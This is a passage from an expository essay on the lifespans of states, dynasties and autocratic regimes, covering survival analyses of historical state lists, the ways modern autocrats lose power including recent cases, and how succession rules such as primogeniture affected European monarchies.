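For MOROS, Kemp defined a state as a set of central institutions that takes resources by force from the people of a territory and imposes rules on them. A state also had to rule more than one city and have a government that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. He took most of his dates from an encyclopedia of empires, a database of states since 1815, Taagepera and Seshat. He added 22 states, mainly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms, and dropped 30 whose dates or statehood were too uncertain. Where historians disagreed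 about a date, he recorded the earliest and latest credible ones.

MOROS shares entries with Seshat, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent lists would be. MOROS also includes data from the surveys Arbesman used.

Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. Here is an invented example with 1,000 states, counted in periods of 50 years:

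| Age in years | Still standing at the start | Ended in this period | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 50–100 | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| 100–150 | 765 | 153 | 20% |
| 150–200 | 612 | 153 | 25% |
| 200–250 | 459 | 115 | 25% |
| 250–300 | 344 | 86 | 25% |

Fewer states end after age 200, but only because fewer are left. The risk to each survivor has stopped rising, but it hasn't fallen.

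The real states followed a similar pattern. Their risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. Resilience's headline, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), is therefore misleading, because the result doesn't show that states are due to end at 200 years. A few states lasted for millennia because their risk leveled off, whereas the human risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. The university also reports similar patterns in Europe, the early Americas and China.

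In *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, an interview with Wageningen University's magazine Resource, Scheffer said that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival. He and his co-authors left out states after 1800 partly because many of them still exist. Survival analysis can include such states by counting one founded in 1850, for example, as having survived to its present age. But Scheffer thinks modern technology and economic cooperation may make states more stable, so he doesn't assume that the 200-year pattern still holds.

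### What might wear a state out

Scheffer and colleagues suggest four causes: environmental damage, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions (rules that let a few people live off everyone else). The last two overlap with the theories of elite competition. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter made the best-known argument about complexity. He argued that a state solves each problem by adding officials and rules, and that later additions cost more and achieve less, until the state has nothing in reserve for a bad year.

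Any of these could make the hazard rise over two centuries, so the curve can't show which did. Scheffer accepts this. Tim Kohler, another co-author, argues that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that whether they destroy a state depends on its condition beforehand.

If Scheffer is right, an ageing society should take longer to recover from each crisis. The Pueblo peoples, maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States, went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which their population fell and violence increased. They recovered more slowly each time. The crises came at irregular intervals of 190, 255 and 140 years, about two centuries on average. Researchers have found similar slowing among Europe's first farmers. Scheffer doesn't regard these examples as conclusive, and most premodern states left no records that would allow the same test.

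### Three readings of the Chinese dynasties

Chinese dynasties are a good test of whether a dynasty's risk of ending changes with age, because their dates are unusually well recorded. Even so, analyses of dynasty lists have variously found that this risk falls, stays constant or rises.

Lam, Bellavia and colleagues (2010), in *Bilinear effect in complex systems*, ranked the dynasties from longest to shortest and plotted length against rank, first for 31 main dynasties and then for 74, including local powers and provisional governments. Both plots looked like two straight lines meeting at about 57 years. Among the 31, dynasties next to each other in the ranking differed by about 3.6 years below the break and 22.2 years above it. Lam and colleagues concluded that a dynasty became stronger once it had survived for 57 years, perhaps because it had learned and reorganised.

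Their plot implies that a dynasty's annual risk of ending, or hazard, falls from about 2.5 percent just before the break to about 0.4 percent just after it. About 11 dynasties remain at that point. One ends every 3.6 years before the break, which gives a hazard of 1 / (11 × 3.6), and one ends every 22.2 years after it, which gives 1 / (11 × 22.2).

The hazard drops to about a sixth of its former level at the break, which would not happen if dynasties aged steadily. Along each line, though, the hazard rises, because endings come at the same pace while fewer dynasties remain. It starts at about 1 percent, climbs to 2.5 percent, drops to 0.4 percent at the break, and returns to more than 2 percent when only two dynasties are left. These figures are approximate, partly because Lam and colleagues plotted dynasties of equal length as a single point, so the 31 dynasties fill 27 places. Counting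 the ties would leave about 13 dynasties at the break instead of 11, and the hazards before and after it would be about 2.1 and 0.35 percent, still a sixfold drop.

There is no obvious reason for a dynasty's prospects to change at 57 years. A similar plot would appear if dynasties faced the same risk of ending every year. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the expected gap between neighbouring dynasties is about 5 years when 20 remain and 20 years when 5 remain, which is close to the gaps in the plot. The resulting smooth curve is easy to mistake for two straight lines. Lam and colleagues also found two-line plots in airline quality ratings and in online votes for Chinese comic actors, so the pattern may be common in ranked lists.

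They supported their reading with a model in which cities pay taxes to provinces, provinces pay the court, and the court gives grants to provinces. A regime ends when the court runs out of resources. The model generates two lines, but its cities never earn anything new, and in the published runs they lose 30 percent of what they have every year, so every regime is bound to run out.

*Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) fits the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the failure of materials, to the durations of dynasties. The hazard, or yearly risk that a dynasty ends, is C·m·t^(m−1) at age t, so it is constant if m is 1 and rises with age if m is larger. For 31 Chinese dynasties m was 0.999, which means an almost constant hazard of about 1 percent a year. For 28 Egyptian dynasties m was 1.423, and the hazard rises from about 0.7 percent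 a year at age 50 to 1.2 percent at age 200.

Chen and colleagues then combined the two lists, because their averages and spreads did not differ significantly, and got 1.150. But with only about 30 dynasties in each list, a test could easily miss a real difference.

The 31 published lengths of Chinese dynasties are more informative when grouped into age bands. The hazard for each band is the number of dynasties that ended in it divided by the total years that dynasties spent in it.

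| Age in years | Still standing at the start | Ended | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 31 | 14 | 1.2% |
| 50–100 | 17 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 100–150 | 13 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 150–200 | 9 | 4 | 1.1% |
| 200–300 | 5 | 5 | 1.7% |

These figures could be read as supporting any of the theories, because the risk halves after 50 years, then rises for two centuries, and is flat on average over the whole period. But most of the bands contain only four endings, so the true rate in those bands could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two and a half times the figure shown.

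Chi Xu, a co-author of the 2023 study, points out that no Chinese dynasty has lasted much more than 300 years. This could happen even if dynasties did not become more likely to end as they aged. With a constant 1 percent chance of ending each year, a dynasty would have a 5 percent chance of reaching 300 years, and there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 31 dynasties would reach it.

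### Why the results differ

Most of the samples are too small to detect moderate ageing. Suppose that a state's hazard is 0.2 percent a year at its founding, rises steadily to 0.6 percent by age 200 and then stays there. The mean life is about 220 years, the same as in Arbesman's sample, and 74 percent of these states survive to age 100, compared with 64 percent under a constant hazard with the same mean. A standard test on 41 empires can rule out a constant hazard only if the gap is at least about 17 percentage points, so Arbesman could easily have missed a threefold increase in risk. With 168 empires, a gap of about 8 points is enough, so Ciliberti's result is a more serious challenge to the case for ageing. It is also the main work since 2023 to contradict Scheffer and colleagues, though Ciliberti doesn't discuss their study.

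A dynasty's length also depends on the dates chosen. Chen and colleagues give the Qing 295 years, which means counting from 1616, when a Manchu leader proclaimed a new dynasty in the northeast. Counting from the capture of Beijing in 1644 gives 267. Their 231 years for the Western Han include the reign of the usurper Wang Mang, and their list omits the Qin, which lasted fifteen years. Their results hardly changed when they added random errors of 10 percent to the lengths, but that check doesn't cover the choice of which dynasties to include.

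Short-lived states are the easiest to overlook, because they left few records. Kemp's rule about charisma is sensible, but it would also tend to exclude states that ended when their founders died. Suppose the true hazard is a constant 0.5 percent a year, so about 22 percent of surviving states end in every 50 years. If compilers miss half of those that ended before age 50, only about 12 percent of the states on their list will have ended by that age. The hazard will seem to rise sharply with age even though it is constant. These omissions could explain some of the early rise that Scheffer and colleagues found, but they would have much less effect on the estimated hazard for states in their second century.

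Kemp excluded Venice and Elam, a kingdom in what is now Iran, while Ciliberti counted both among the five longest-lived empires. Excluding such states makes old states look more likely to end.

### Sturdy and fragile states

Lists also mix sturdy states with fragile ones. In the invented country from the first section, half of the new houses are good, with a hazard of 1 percent, and half are bad, with a hazard of 2 percent, so the average hazard is 1.5 percent. After 100 years, 73 percent of the surviving houses are good, and the average hazard has fallen to about 1.3 percent. No house has improved, but a researcher who saw only the dates might conclude, as Lam and colleagues did, that survival makes a dynasty stronger. Demographers call such hidden differences frailty, and according to *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of health in medieval London, they can make a whole population's death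 rates hard to interpret.

If bad dynasties fall sooner than good ones, the hazard, or risk of falling at a given age, should decline with age unless the dynasties themselves decay. A constant hazard could mean that neither selection nor decay is happening, or that the two cancel out. A rising hazard is easier to interpret, because losing the fragile states can only lower the average. If the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found isn't caused by short-lived states missing from the data, at least some states must have become more vulnerable as they aged. The hazard then levelled off, perhaps because each state stopped becoming more vulnerable, or because the survivors continued to weaken while the most fragile states dropped out.

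### What counts as an end

Perhaps the greatest difficulty is that the lists count coups, conquests and collapses all as endings. Ciliberti counts each Chinese dynasty separately but treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state that lasted more than a thousand years, although many families held the throne. If he had counted those families separately too, he would have recorded many short durations instead of one very long one.

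Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) offers a stricter version of MOROS, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. By that rule, a general who seizes the throne hasn't ended the state. This version is better for studying collapse, but it leaves out many of the events that matter for correction. CSER also lists 59 "mega-empires" that each covered more than a million square kilometres at some point. It recommends analysing all the versions.

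A state's age may matter more for some kinds of ending than for others, since a neighbour might invade at any time but an overcrowded elite takes generations to develop. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which growing neighbours annexed about 70 percent of states, and the other 30 percent collapsed because their elites had run out of positions. Large states were more prone to collapse, since few rivals could conquer them. If real states behaved like this, lists of large empires should show most clearly that the risk of ending rises with age, yet Arbesman and Ciliberti found no sign of this in theirs. Kemp plans to record the cause of each ending, which would help to show whether the effect of age depends on the cause.

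### Ibn Khaldun's 120 years

If Ibn Khaldun's limit of 120 years was right, few dynasties should end within their first 40 years, and few should last much beyond 120. The table compares these predictions with the data. The Chinese row is based on a count of the dynasty lengths that Chen and colleagues published, and the other rows are based on fitted curves.

| | End within 40 years | Last beyond 120 | Last beyond 240 |
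|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean life 120 years | 28% | 37% | 14% |
| Chinese dynasties (Chen and colleagues) | 39% | 32% | 10% |
| Egyptian dynasties (Chen and colleagues) | 16% | 45% | 12% |
| Empires (Arbesman) | 17% | 58% | 34% |
| Empires (Ciliberti) | 13% | 67% | 45% |

The empires are a poor test of Ibn Khaldun's claim because one empire can have many ruling houses, and he was writing mostly about houses. The Chinese dynasties are a fairer test, and many of them were shorter or longer than he predicted. Of the 31, twelve ended within 40 years, ten lasted more than 120, and only five lasted between 80 and 160. Their mean was 98 years. Wang's average of 70 is probably lower because Wang counted more of the small houses. But few dynasties lasted close to the mean, since none ended between 59 and 103 years.

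The Egyptian dynasties fit Ibn Khaldun's account better. Few ended early, their risk of ending rose with age, and the median was about 108 years, but nearly half lasted longer than he thought usual. Neither list includes the North African and Middle Eastern dynasties he knew best, which ruled areas where tribes lived close to the cities. The data therefore count against 120 years as a general rule, but they don't test his explanation in the places where he thought it applied.

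Ibn Khaldun's broader claim that dynasties weaken with age has more support than his estimate of how long they last. But he compared their decline to old age, which only gets worse, while Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk of a state ending stopped rising after about two centuries. Their result fits better with the exception he made for old dynasties that survive because their subjects are used to obeying them.

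## How modern autocracies fall

Records since 1946 are much fuller than the lists of premodern states, so political scientists have been able to date the end of most modern autocracies and identify who ended them.

### Where one regime ends and another begins

The data that Geddes and colleagues compiled cover independent countries with more than a million people from 1946 to 2010. In their coding, an autocratic regime starts when someone takes power without a reasonably fair election. It also starts when an elected government restricts competition, for example by arresting opposition politicians, or when the army keeps a popular party off the ballot. The regime ends when one of these things happens:

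- Its candidate loses a competitive election and the winner takes office.
- A coup, uprising, civil war or invasion throws it out, and the new rulers choose leaders by different rules.
- The ruling group changes its own rules so much that leaders come from a different group.

Coups take the most judgement to classify. A successor from the old ruler's inner circle leaves the regime in place, but a coup by officers from another ethnic group can end it. Men with military backgrounds governed Bolivia through the late 1960s and most of the 1970s, but the data set divides their rule into three regimes: General Barrientos's alliance with civilian groups, a junta of senior commanders that took over in 1969, and Colonel Banzer's personal rule from 1971.

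Geddes and colleagues also sort regimes by who controls policy, appointments and the security forces. A royal family controls them in a monarchy, a ruling party in a dominant-party regime (often called single-party), and the officers acting together in a military regime. In a personalist regime, one man controls all three, whether or not he is an officer. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but he shut most of the army out of decisions, so his regime counts as personalist. A rival data set classifies every autocracy led by a current or former officer as military, and it has more than twice as many years of military rule.

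### How long each type lasts

The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, but the types differ a great deal.

| Type of regime | Median life | How it usually ended |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 8 years (military and personalist together) | More often through elections or rule changes than by force |
| Personalist | 8 years (military and personalist together) | By force in more than 80% of cases |
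| Dominant-party | About 23 years | By force in more than 60% of cases |
| Monarchy | About 23 years | By force in most cases |

About 13 percent of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. At those rates, half of all military regimes would end within five years, but only a tenth of monarchies. The figure for monarchies comes from only 19 cases, 12 of which had collapsed by the time Geddes and colleagues wrote. The fragile monarchies also fell in the first decades after the Second World War, so the survival of the rest is weak evidence about monarchy in general.

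Military regimes give up power more easily partly because officers can return to the barracks and keep their careers. A personalist dictator usually has nowhere safe to go. Immediately after losing power, 69 percent of these dictators went into exile, went to prison or were killed, compared with 37 percent of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. Among leaders who fell along with their regimes, 60 percent escaped punishment if a democracy followed, but only 27 percent did if another autocracy followed. A dictator who expects to lose to rebels has good reason to keep fighting, and knowing that he won't negotiate gives his opponents good reason to take up arms.

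It is harder to say how often these regimes fell because they had governed badly. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors had concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues pointed out that this work measured how long a country stayed autocratic, so it did not count one general overthrowing another after a crash as a fall. Przeworski had therefore found that crises do not make democracy more likely. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of *How Dictatorships Work*, a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, reports that economic crises often hasten an autocracy's fall. That is some evidence that governing badly makes a regime more likely to fall, although a collapse in world prices can also cause a crisis under a competent government.

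### Most autocrats lose power to insiders

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik traced how 303 autocrats lost office between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left by a constitutional route such as an election or a hereditary succession. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

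Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, even when the insiders were civilians. Wang's figure for Chinese emperors was 58 percent.

According to Majalla, only about a third of autocracies ended with a coup, and about a quarter ended with an election. Insiders who remove a ruler often want to keep the regime because it gives them their jobs.

Svolik's categories also separate events that often happen together. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, but the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the streets. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days soldiers had arrested him. Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, but the army's refusal was just as important.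 If the generals had responded to the same protests by removing Ceaușescu themselves, his fall would have counted as a coup.

### How a ruler outgrows his allies

A dictator needs allies, such as generals, party officials or businessmen, who together with him hold enough power to keep the regime in place. No court can enforce their agreement to share power, so the allies can protect their position only by threatening to remove him. Svolik uses the term "contested autocracy" for a regime in which this threat still works. His 2009 article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, formally models how a ruler can exploit his position to take power from the allies who are supposed to restrain him.

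The ruler's allies can't always tell whether he is taking power from them, and a rebellion might fail. An invented example, much simpler than Svolik's model, shows how these two problems combine. Suppose the allies lose 100 points if a rebellion fails, because they go to prison or die, and nothing if it succeeds, because it restores the old bargain. They lose 60 points if they let the ruler take some of their power. If a rebellion has a 60 percent chance of success, their expected loss from rebelling is 40 points, so they should rebel only if they are more than two-thirds sure that he is taking power.

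The ruler then fires a general who may or may not have been corrupt. The allies think there is a fifty-fifty chance that this is a power grab, so they do nothing. It was a power grab, and the general's replacement is the ruler's cousin, which makes a future rebellion less likely to succeed.

| Power grabs the allies have let pass | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Expected cost of rebelling | How sure the allies must be before they rebel |
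|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 83% |
| 2 | 40% | 60 | Completely sure |
| 3 | 30% | 70 | They never rebel |

After three such power grabs, the allies won't rebel even if they catch the ruler attempting another. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. He expects established autocrats to be rare, because a ruler has to get away with several power grabs in a row to become one, but they tend to last for decades. Their inner circle seldom removes them. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

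Party committees that meet regularly and follow written rules can help a ruler's allies by making power grabs easier to see. In the example, allies who knew for certain what the ruler was doing would rebel against the first grab, so he would probably not attempt it. By the fourth, knowing would no longer help them. Svolik used this argument to explain why China's rules on collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but had not restrained Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping.

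Svolik's theory would explain the end of China's presidential term limit in 2018 if the balance of power had shifted towards Xi Jinping. But outsiders can rarely observe this balance within a politburo, so they can easily infer a shift after a rule has been broken but struggle to predict one.

If Svolik is right, insiders are best able to correct bad rule early in a ruler's time in office. A ruler whose failures become obvious only after fifteen years may already have taken power away from the people best placed to remove him.

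An army strong enough to crush a revolt is also strong enough to seize power, and it can demand privileges for its loyalty. Egypt's army, for example, runs a large group of businesses. Tunisia's president Ben Ali, who had taken power from his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and poorly equipped, but he still fled in 2011 after weeks of protests. Paine, a political scientist, describes a similar trade-off in appointing ministers. In the data he used, groups with positions of power in the central government were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. But excluded elites may organise a revolt instead, and a narrow government may be too weak to stop it.

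### Regimes that began in revolution

Some autocracies have lasted much longer than these medians. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way attribute this to their origins in violent revolution. They found that 71 percent of regimes since 1900 that took power this way and then tried to remake society lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. If the risk of ending were constant, about 1.1 percent of the revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent of the others would have ended each year. The lower rate is close to that of the Chinese dynasties.

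Revolutionary governments often start by recklessly seizing land, attacking churches or trying to spread their revolution abroad, which leads to civil war or invasion. The Bolsheviks fought several White armies, Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. Some regimes don't survive this. The Khmer Rouge, for example, attacked Vietnam, which drove them out of Cambodia's capital in 1979.

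Levitsky and Way argue that a regime which does survive comes out of the war much stronger:

- Its leaders have learned to fear disunity, so the elite is less likely to split.
- The revolutionaries built the army themselves and commanded it, so a coup is less likely.
- They have destroyed the landowners, churches and old officer corps that might have organised a revolt.

The cohesion that Levitsky and Way describe resembles Ibn Khaldun's asabiyya, since shared danger creates both and later generations lose them. But the cohesion they describe binds members of a party who fought for the state, while asabiyya binds people who have lived a hard life together.

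Levitsky and Way had only about twenty cases, and a movement that can win a revolutionary war is probably already better organised than most. Winning may therefore be a sign of existing strength as well as a source of it. Bolivia's 1952 revolution is evidence that such wars do create strength. Its leaders soon became more moderate, fought no such war and allowed the army to rebuild, and the army overthrew them in 1964.

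The end of the Cold War also fits the theory fairly well. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988, and the old regime survived in five of them. Four of these regimes, in China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, had fought their way to power. The Soviet army had installed the fifth, in North Korea, but that regime soon fought a war of its own. Most of the regimes that the Soviet army had set up in eastern Europe collapsed within a few months. But the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia also had revolutionary origins, and neither survived as a state.

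### What each route requires

Regimes fall by five main routes, and each depends on particular people being willing to act.

| Route | What people have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coup or elite split | A few officers or officials plot in secret, and the rest of the army doesn't stop them | Ghana, 1966 |
| Mass protest | Large crowds come out at the same time, and soldiers refuse to fire on them | Romania, 1989 |
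| Election | Opposition parties organise, officials count the votes honestly, and the ruler leaves | Mexico, 2000 |
| Civil war | Rebels keep an army supplied until government soldiers stop fighting | Syria, 2024 |
| Foreign force | Another government accepts the cost of an invasion, and the regime's troops can't stop it | Iraq, 2003 |

A modern autocracy usually falls only when someone on its own side refuses an order or changes sides. Soldiers matter most because they have the weapons, but election officials matter too because they can falsify results to keep a ruler in power. Elections are still risky for autocrats. According to Majalla, they hold them partly because low turnout shows which local officials are incompetent and a big win discourages challengers.

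Everyone involved also has to guess what others will do. A soldier who refuses to shoot may face execution if he is alone, but not if the whole army refuses. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference in how people respond to each other can change what a whole crowd does. Imagine 100 people in a square. The first will riot whatever others do, the second will riot if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, the first person riots alone. An observer who had interviewed most of the people in these two nearly identical crowds couldn't tell which would bring down a government. This helps to explain Goldstone's point that the pressure behind a revolution is easier to measure than its timing is to predict.

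The mix of ways autocrats lose power has changed over time. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, written after the Arab Spring, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argued that popular protest was becoming a more common cause and coups a less common one. They linked the change to the end of the Cold War, after which foreign powers had less reason to support coups and military regimes became much rarer. But soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon between 2020 and 2023, though not all the governments they removed were autocracies.

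### Falls since 2024

The catalogue entry for *Autocratic Regime Data* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) gives June 2014 as the date of its last update, and the data end in 2010. Several newer data sets cover the years since then, but they measure other things:

- Democratic Erosion's *DEED v7 Dataset Release* (2025) covers 23,421 events in 156 countries from 2000 to 2023, including events that destabilized autocracies. An event might be a protest or an arrest, and most such events don't end a regime.
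- Bjørnskov and Rode record successful and failed coups from 1950 to 2024.
- The *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0* classifies countries from 1800 to 2024, with separate categories for absolute monarchies and for military, party-based and personalist rule.
- V-Dem, a research project that scores how democratic countries are, released version 16 of its data in 2026, with scores from 1789 to 2025.

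A democracy score is a poor guide to whether a regime has fallen. V-Dem reported that the United States' score had its largest one-year drop in the country's history between 2024 and 2025, and that only 36 of 25,464 yearly scores worldwide had followed a larger drop. But the American constitution remained in force. Uganda's scores on an older index, Polity, were similar before and after Amin's coup in 1971, although a different group had taken power. To add recent falls to the record, a researcher has to apply Geddes and colleagues' rules to each case.

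Syria is the clearest recent case. Geddes and colleagues classed its regime as a hybrid of dominant-party rule and other types. The Baath Party took power in a coup in 1963, and Hafez al-Assad's faction took over the party in 1970. His son Bashar, who had trained as an eye doctor, became president in 2000. When the Arab Spring began, Bashar froze electricity prices and raised public salaries. When protests spread across Syria in March 2011, his forces began shooting demonstrators. The protests turned into a civil war, which he survived for thirteen years with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah.

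On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in the northwest and took Aleppo within days. Russia was busy with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Assad announced a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers, but many of his troops abandoned their positions. The rebels entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Under the rules of Geddes and colleagues, the regime ended that day, after 61 years. Assad's allies at home never removed him, as Svolik would expect of an established autocrat. His fall also shows that a long-lived regime can depend heavily on foreign protectors, which its type and origins would not reveal.

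In Madagascar, young people began protesting against constant water and power cuts in September 2025. The security forces responded violently, and according to allAfrica's *All of Africa Today* (2026), the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the unrest. On 12 October, after eighteen days of protests, President Andry Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft. allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) reports that the army then installed Colonel Michael Randrianirina, commander of a unit called Capsat, and that most of Rajoelina's members of parliament switched their support to the military. Capsat had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009.

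Rajoelina's removal is one of the more direct recent cases of a ruler falling because of bad government, though activists said a year later that their basic demands had not been met. Whether it counts as the fall of an autocracy depends on how one judges his earlier election victories, the second of which most opposition candidates boycotted.

Guinea-Bissau is harder to classify. The army seized power on 26 November 2025, three days after elections and the day before the results were due. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló announced the coup himself. According to allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026), the opposition suspected him of staging it to avoid defeat, which he has always denied. The junta's prime minister had been one of Embaló's ministers. Under the rules for coding coups, a takeover from within the ruling circle would count only as a change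 of leader.

But in October 2026, after Embaló said he would run for president again, the authorities told him it wasn't safe to return and began removing his associates from the army and the government. The Rio Times' *Guinea-Bissau Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports that the junta had promised elections for 6 December 2026 but by late November had set no new date. If the purge has put a different group in charge, the regime changed almost a year after the coup.

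## What happens when a ruler dies

Coups, revolts and elections remove a ruler only if enough people act, and rulers can try to stop them, but rulers cannot stop old age. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) examined non-monarchical autocrats who had held power for at least twenty years and were still ruling in 1992 or later. Death in office was the most common way they left power, at 31 percent, while revolts removed 24 percent and coups 10 percent. Among personalist rulers aged 65 or more, half died in office. Svolik called such rulers established autocrats, meaning that their inner circle can no longer remove them.

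A ruler may reign for decades before dying. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* (Madarász, Fazekas-Pongor and colleagues, 2023) collected the dates of European rulers from 1354 onwards. Among those who lived to at least 40, the median reign was between 24 and 27 years, depending on the region. Popes reigned for a median of nine years and the doges of Venice for six, because their electors chose old men. Electors who want frequent changes of ruler can therefore choose old candidates.

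Rulers in western Europe lived longer after 1750 but had shorter reigns. Their median age at death rose to 71, from 60 in the previous two and a half centuries. Their heirs came to the throne later, at 40 instead of 27, so the median reign fell from 29 years to 22.

A ruler's death creates the succession problem, the danger a regime faces when power must pass from one ruler to the next. In *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022), the political scientist Jørgen Møller describes the deaths of European monarchs before 1800 as moments of civil and international war, which ended only when a new monarch was secure on the throne.

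### The crown-prince problem

Generals and ministers support a ruler partly because he rewards them, and an old man can't promise that the rewards will continue after his death. If he has named no heir, they start preparing for the struggle to replace him, and some may decide to strike first. Most of his supporters would like to keep the regime going but have nobody to unite behind, which *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) calls the coordination problem.

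Naming an heir reassures people, but it also creates someone who will gain the throne when the ruler dies and who gathers followers while he waits. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Tullock, whose argument Wang applied to China's emperors, thought the danger depended largely on the heir's age.

For example, suppose a king is 55, and he and his possible heirs will all die at 70. A plotter dies if his coup fails, and each heir cares only about how many years he will reign.

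| Heir | Years on the throne if he waits | Years if a coup succeeds now | Chance of success that makes a coup worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother, aged 52 | 3 | 18 | Above 17% |
| Son, aged 30 | 25 | 40 | Above 63% |

It makes sense for the brother to strike even if he will probably fail. The son is usually better off waiting, because a plot is worth the risk to him only if he is fairly confident of success, and most plots against a sitting king have worse odds than that.

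Modern autocrats usually avoid the problem by not naming a successor. Those who do show a preference risk losing power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that many observers trace the elite's discontent with Hosni Mubarak before 2011 to his plan to hand Egypt to his son Gamal. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 and kept control as chair of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev took that post from him and arrested some of Nazarbayev's most powerful allies.

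### Primogeniture in Europe, 1000–1800

European monarchies used three main systems of succession. In an elective monarchy, leading nobles chose the next king, usually from the royal family. This avoided having a crown prince but left the succession uncertain. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic countries, the throne passed to the ruler's next brother. Everyone knew who the heir was, but he was often nearly as old as the king. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited.

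Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs in 42 states. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
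| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

Dividing the depositions by the years reigned gives a yearly risk of deposition of about 0.7 percent under primogeniture, 4 percent under election and 6 percent under agnatic seniority. For a more careful comparison, Kokkonen and Sundell used a Cox model, a form of survival analysis that compares rulers who have reigned for the same length of time. The risk was 75 percent lower under primogeniture than under election, and still 63 percent lower after they allowed for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

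The cause could run the other way, since a king who was already secure would find it easier to make the nobles accept his son. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods within each of the twelve states that changed their rules, and found that the risk was 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison controls for permanent differences between countries, but a king may still have introduced primogeniture just as his family was growing stronger. They also counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year. This reasonably excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes attempts at primogeniture that failed immediately.

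Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by a son. This fits the crown-prince problem, but part of the gap exists because a man who overthrows a king seldom gives the crown to the king's son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge that they couldn't identify the intended heir in each case. The finding still agrees with Wang's evidence that Chinese emperors who had named a crown prince lost their thrones less often.

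In a later study of 27 European monarchies, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that a large family protected the king. Male relatives mainly reduced the risk that outsiders would depose him, while female relatives also reduced the risk from within the family. An uncle with an army could be a rival, but he also had reason to keep the crown in the family. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, about a book that grew out of this research, adds that primogeniture went with fewer civil wars at successions and longer-lived dynasties.

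Primogeniture did not select kings for their ability to rule. Rousseau complained that people would rather risk having children or imbeciles as rulers than argue over how to choose good ones. The other succession rules produced adults who could lead an army, and in the eleventh and twelfth centuries foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states. Primogeniture became an advantage against foreign enemies only after two or three centuries.

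Nineteen states practised primogeniture throughout their existence. Ten survived to 1800, eight joined other states peacefully, and only Mallorca fell to conquest. All eleven states that always used election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative because the states differed in many other ways. If they are right, competition between states favoured primogeniture, which kept the peace at home but left the quality of the next ruler to chance.

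### Deaths as an experiment

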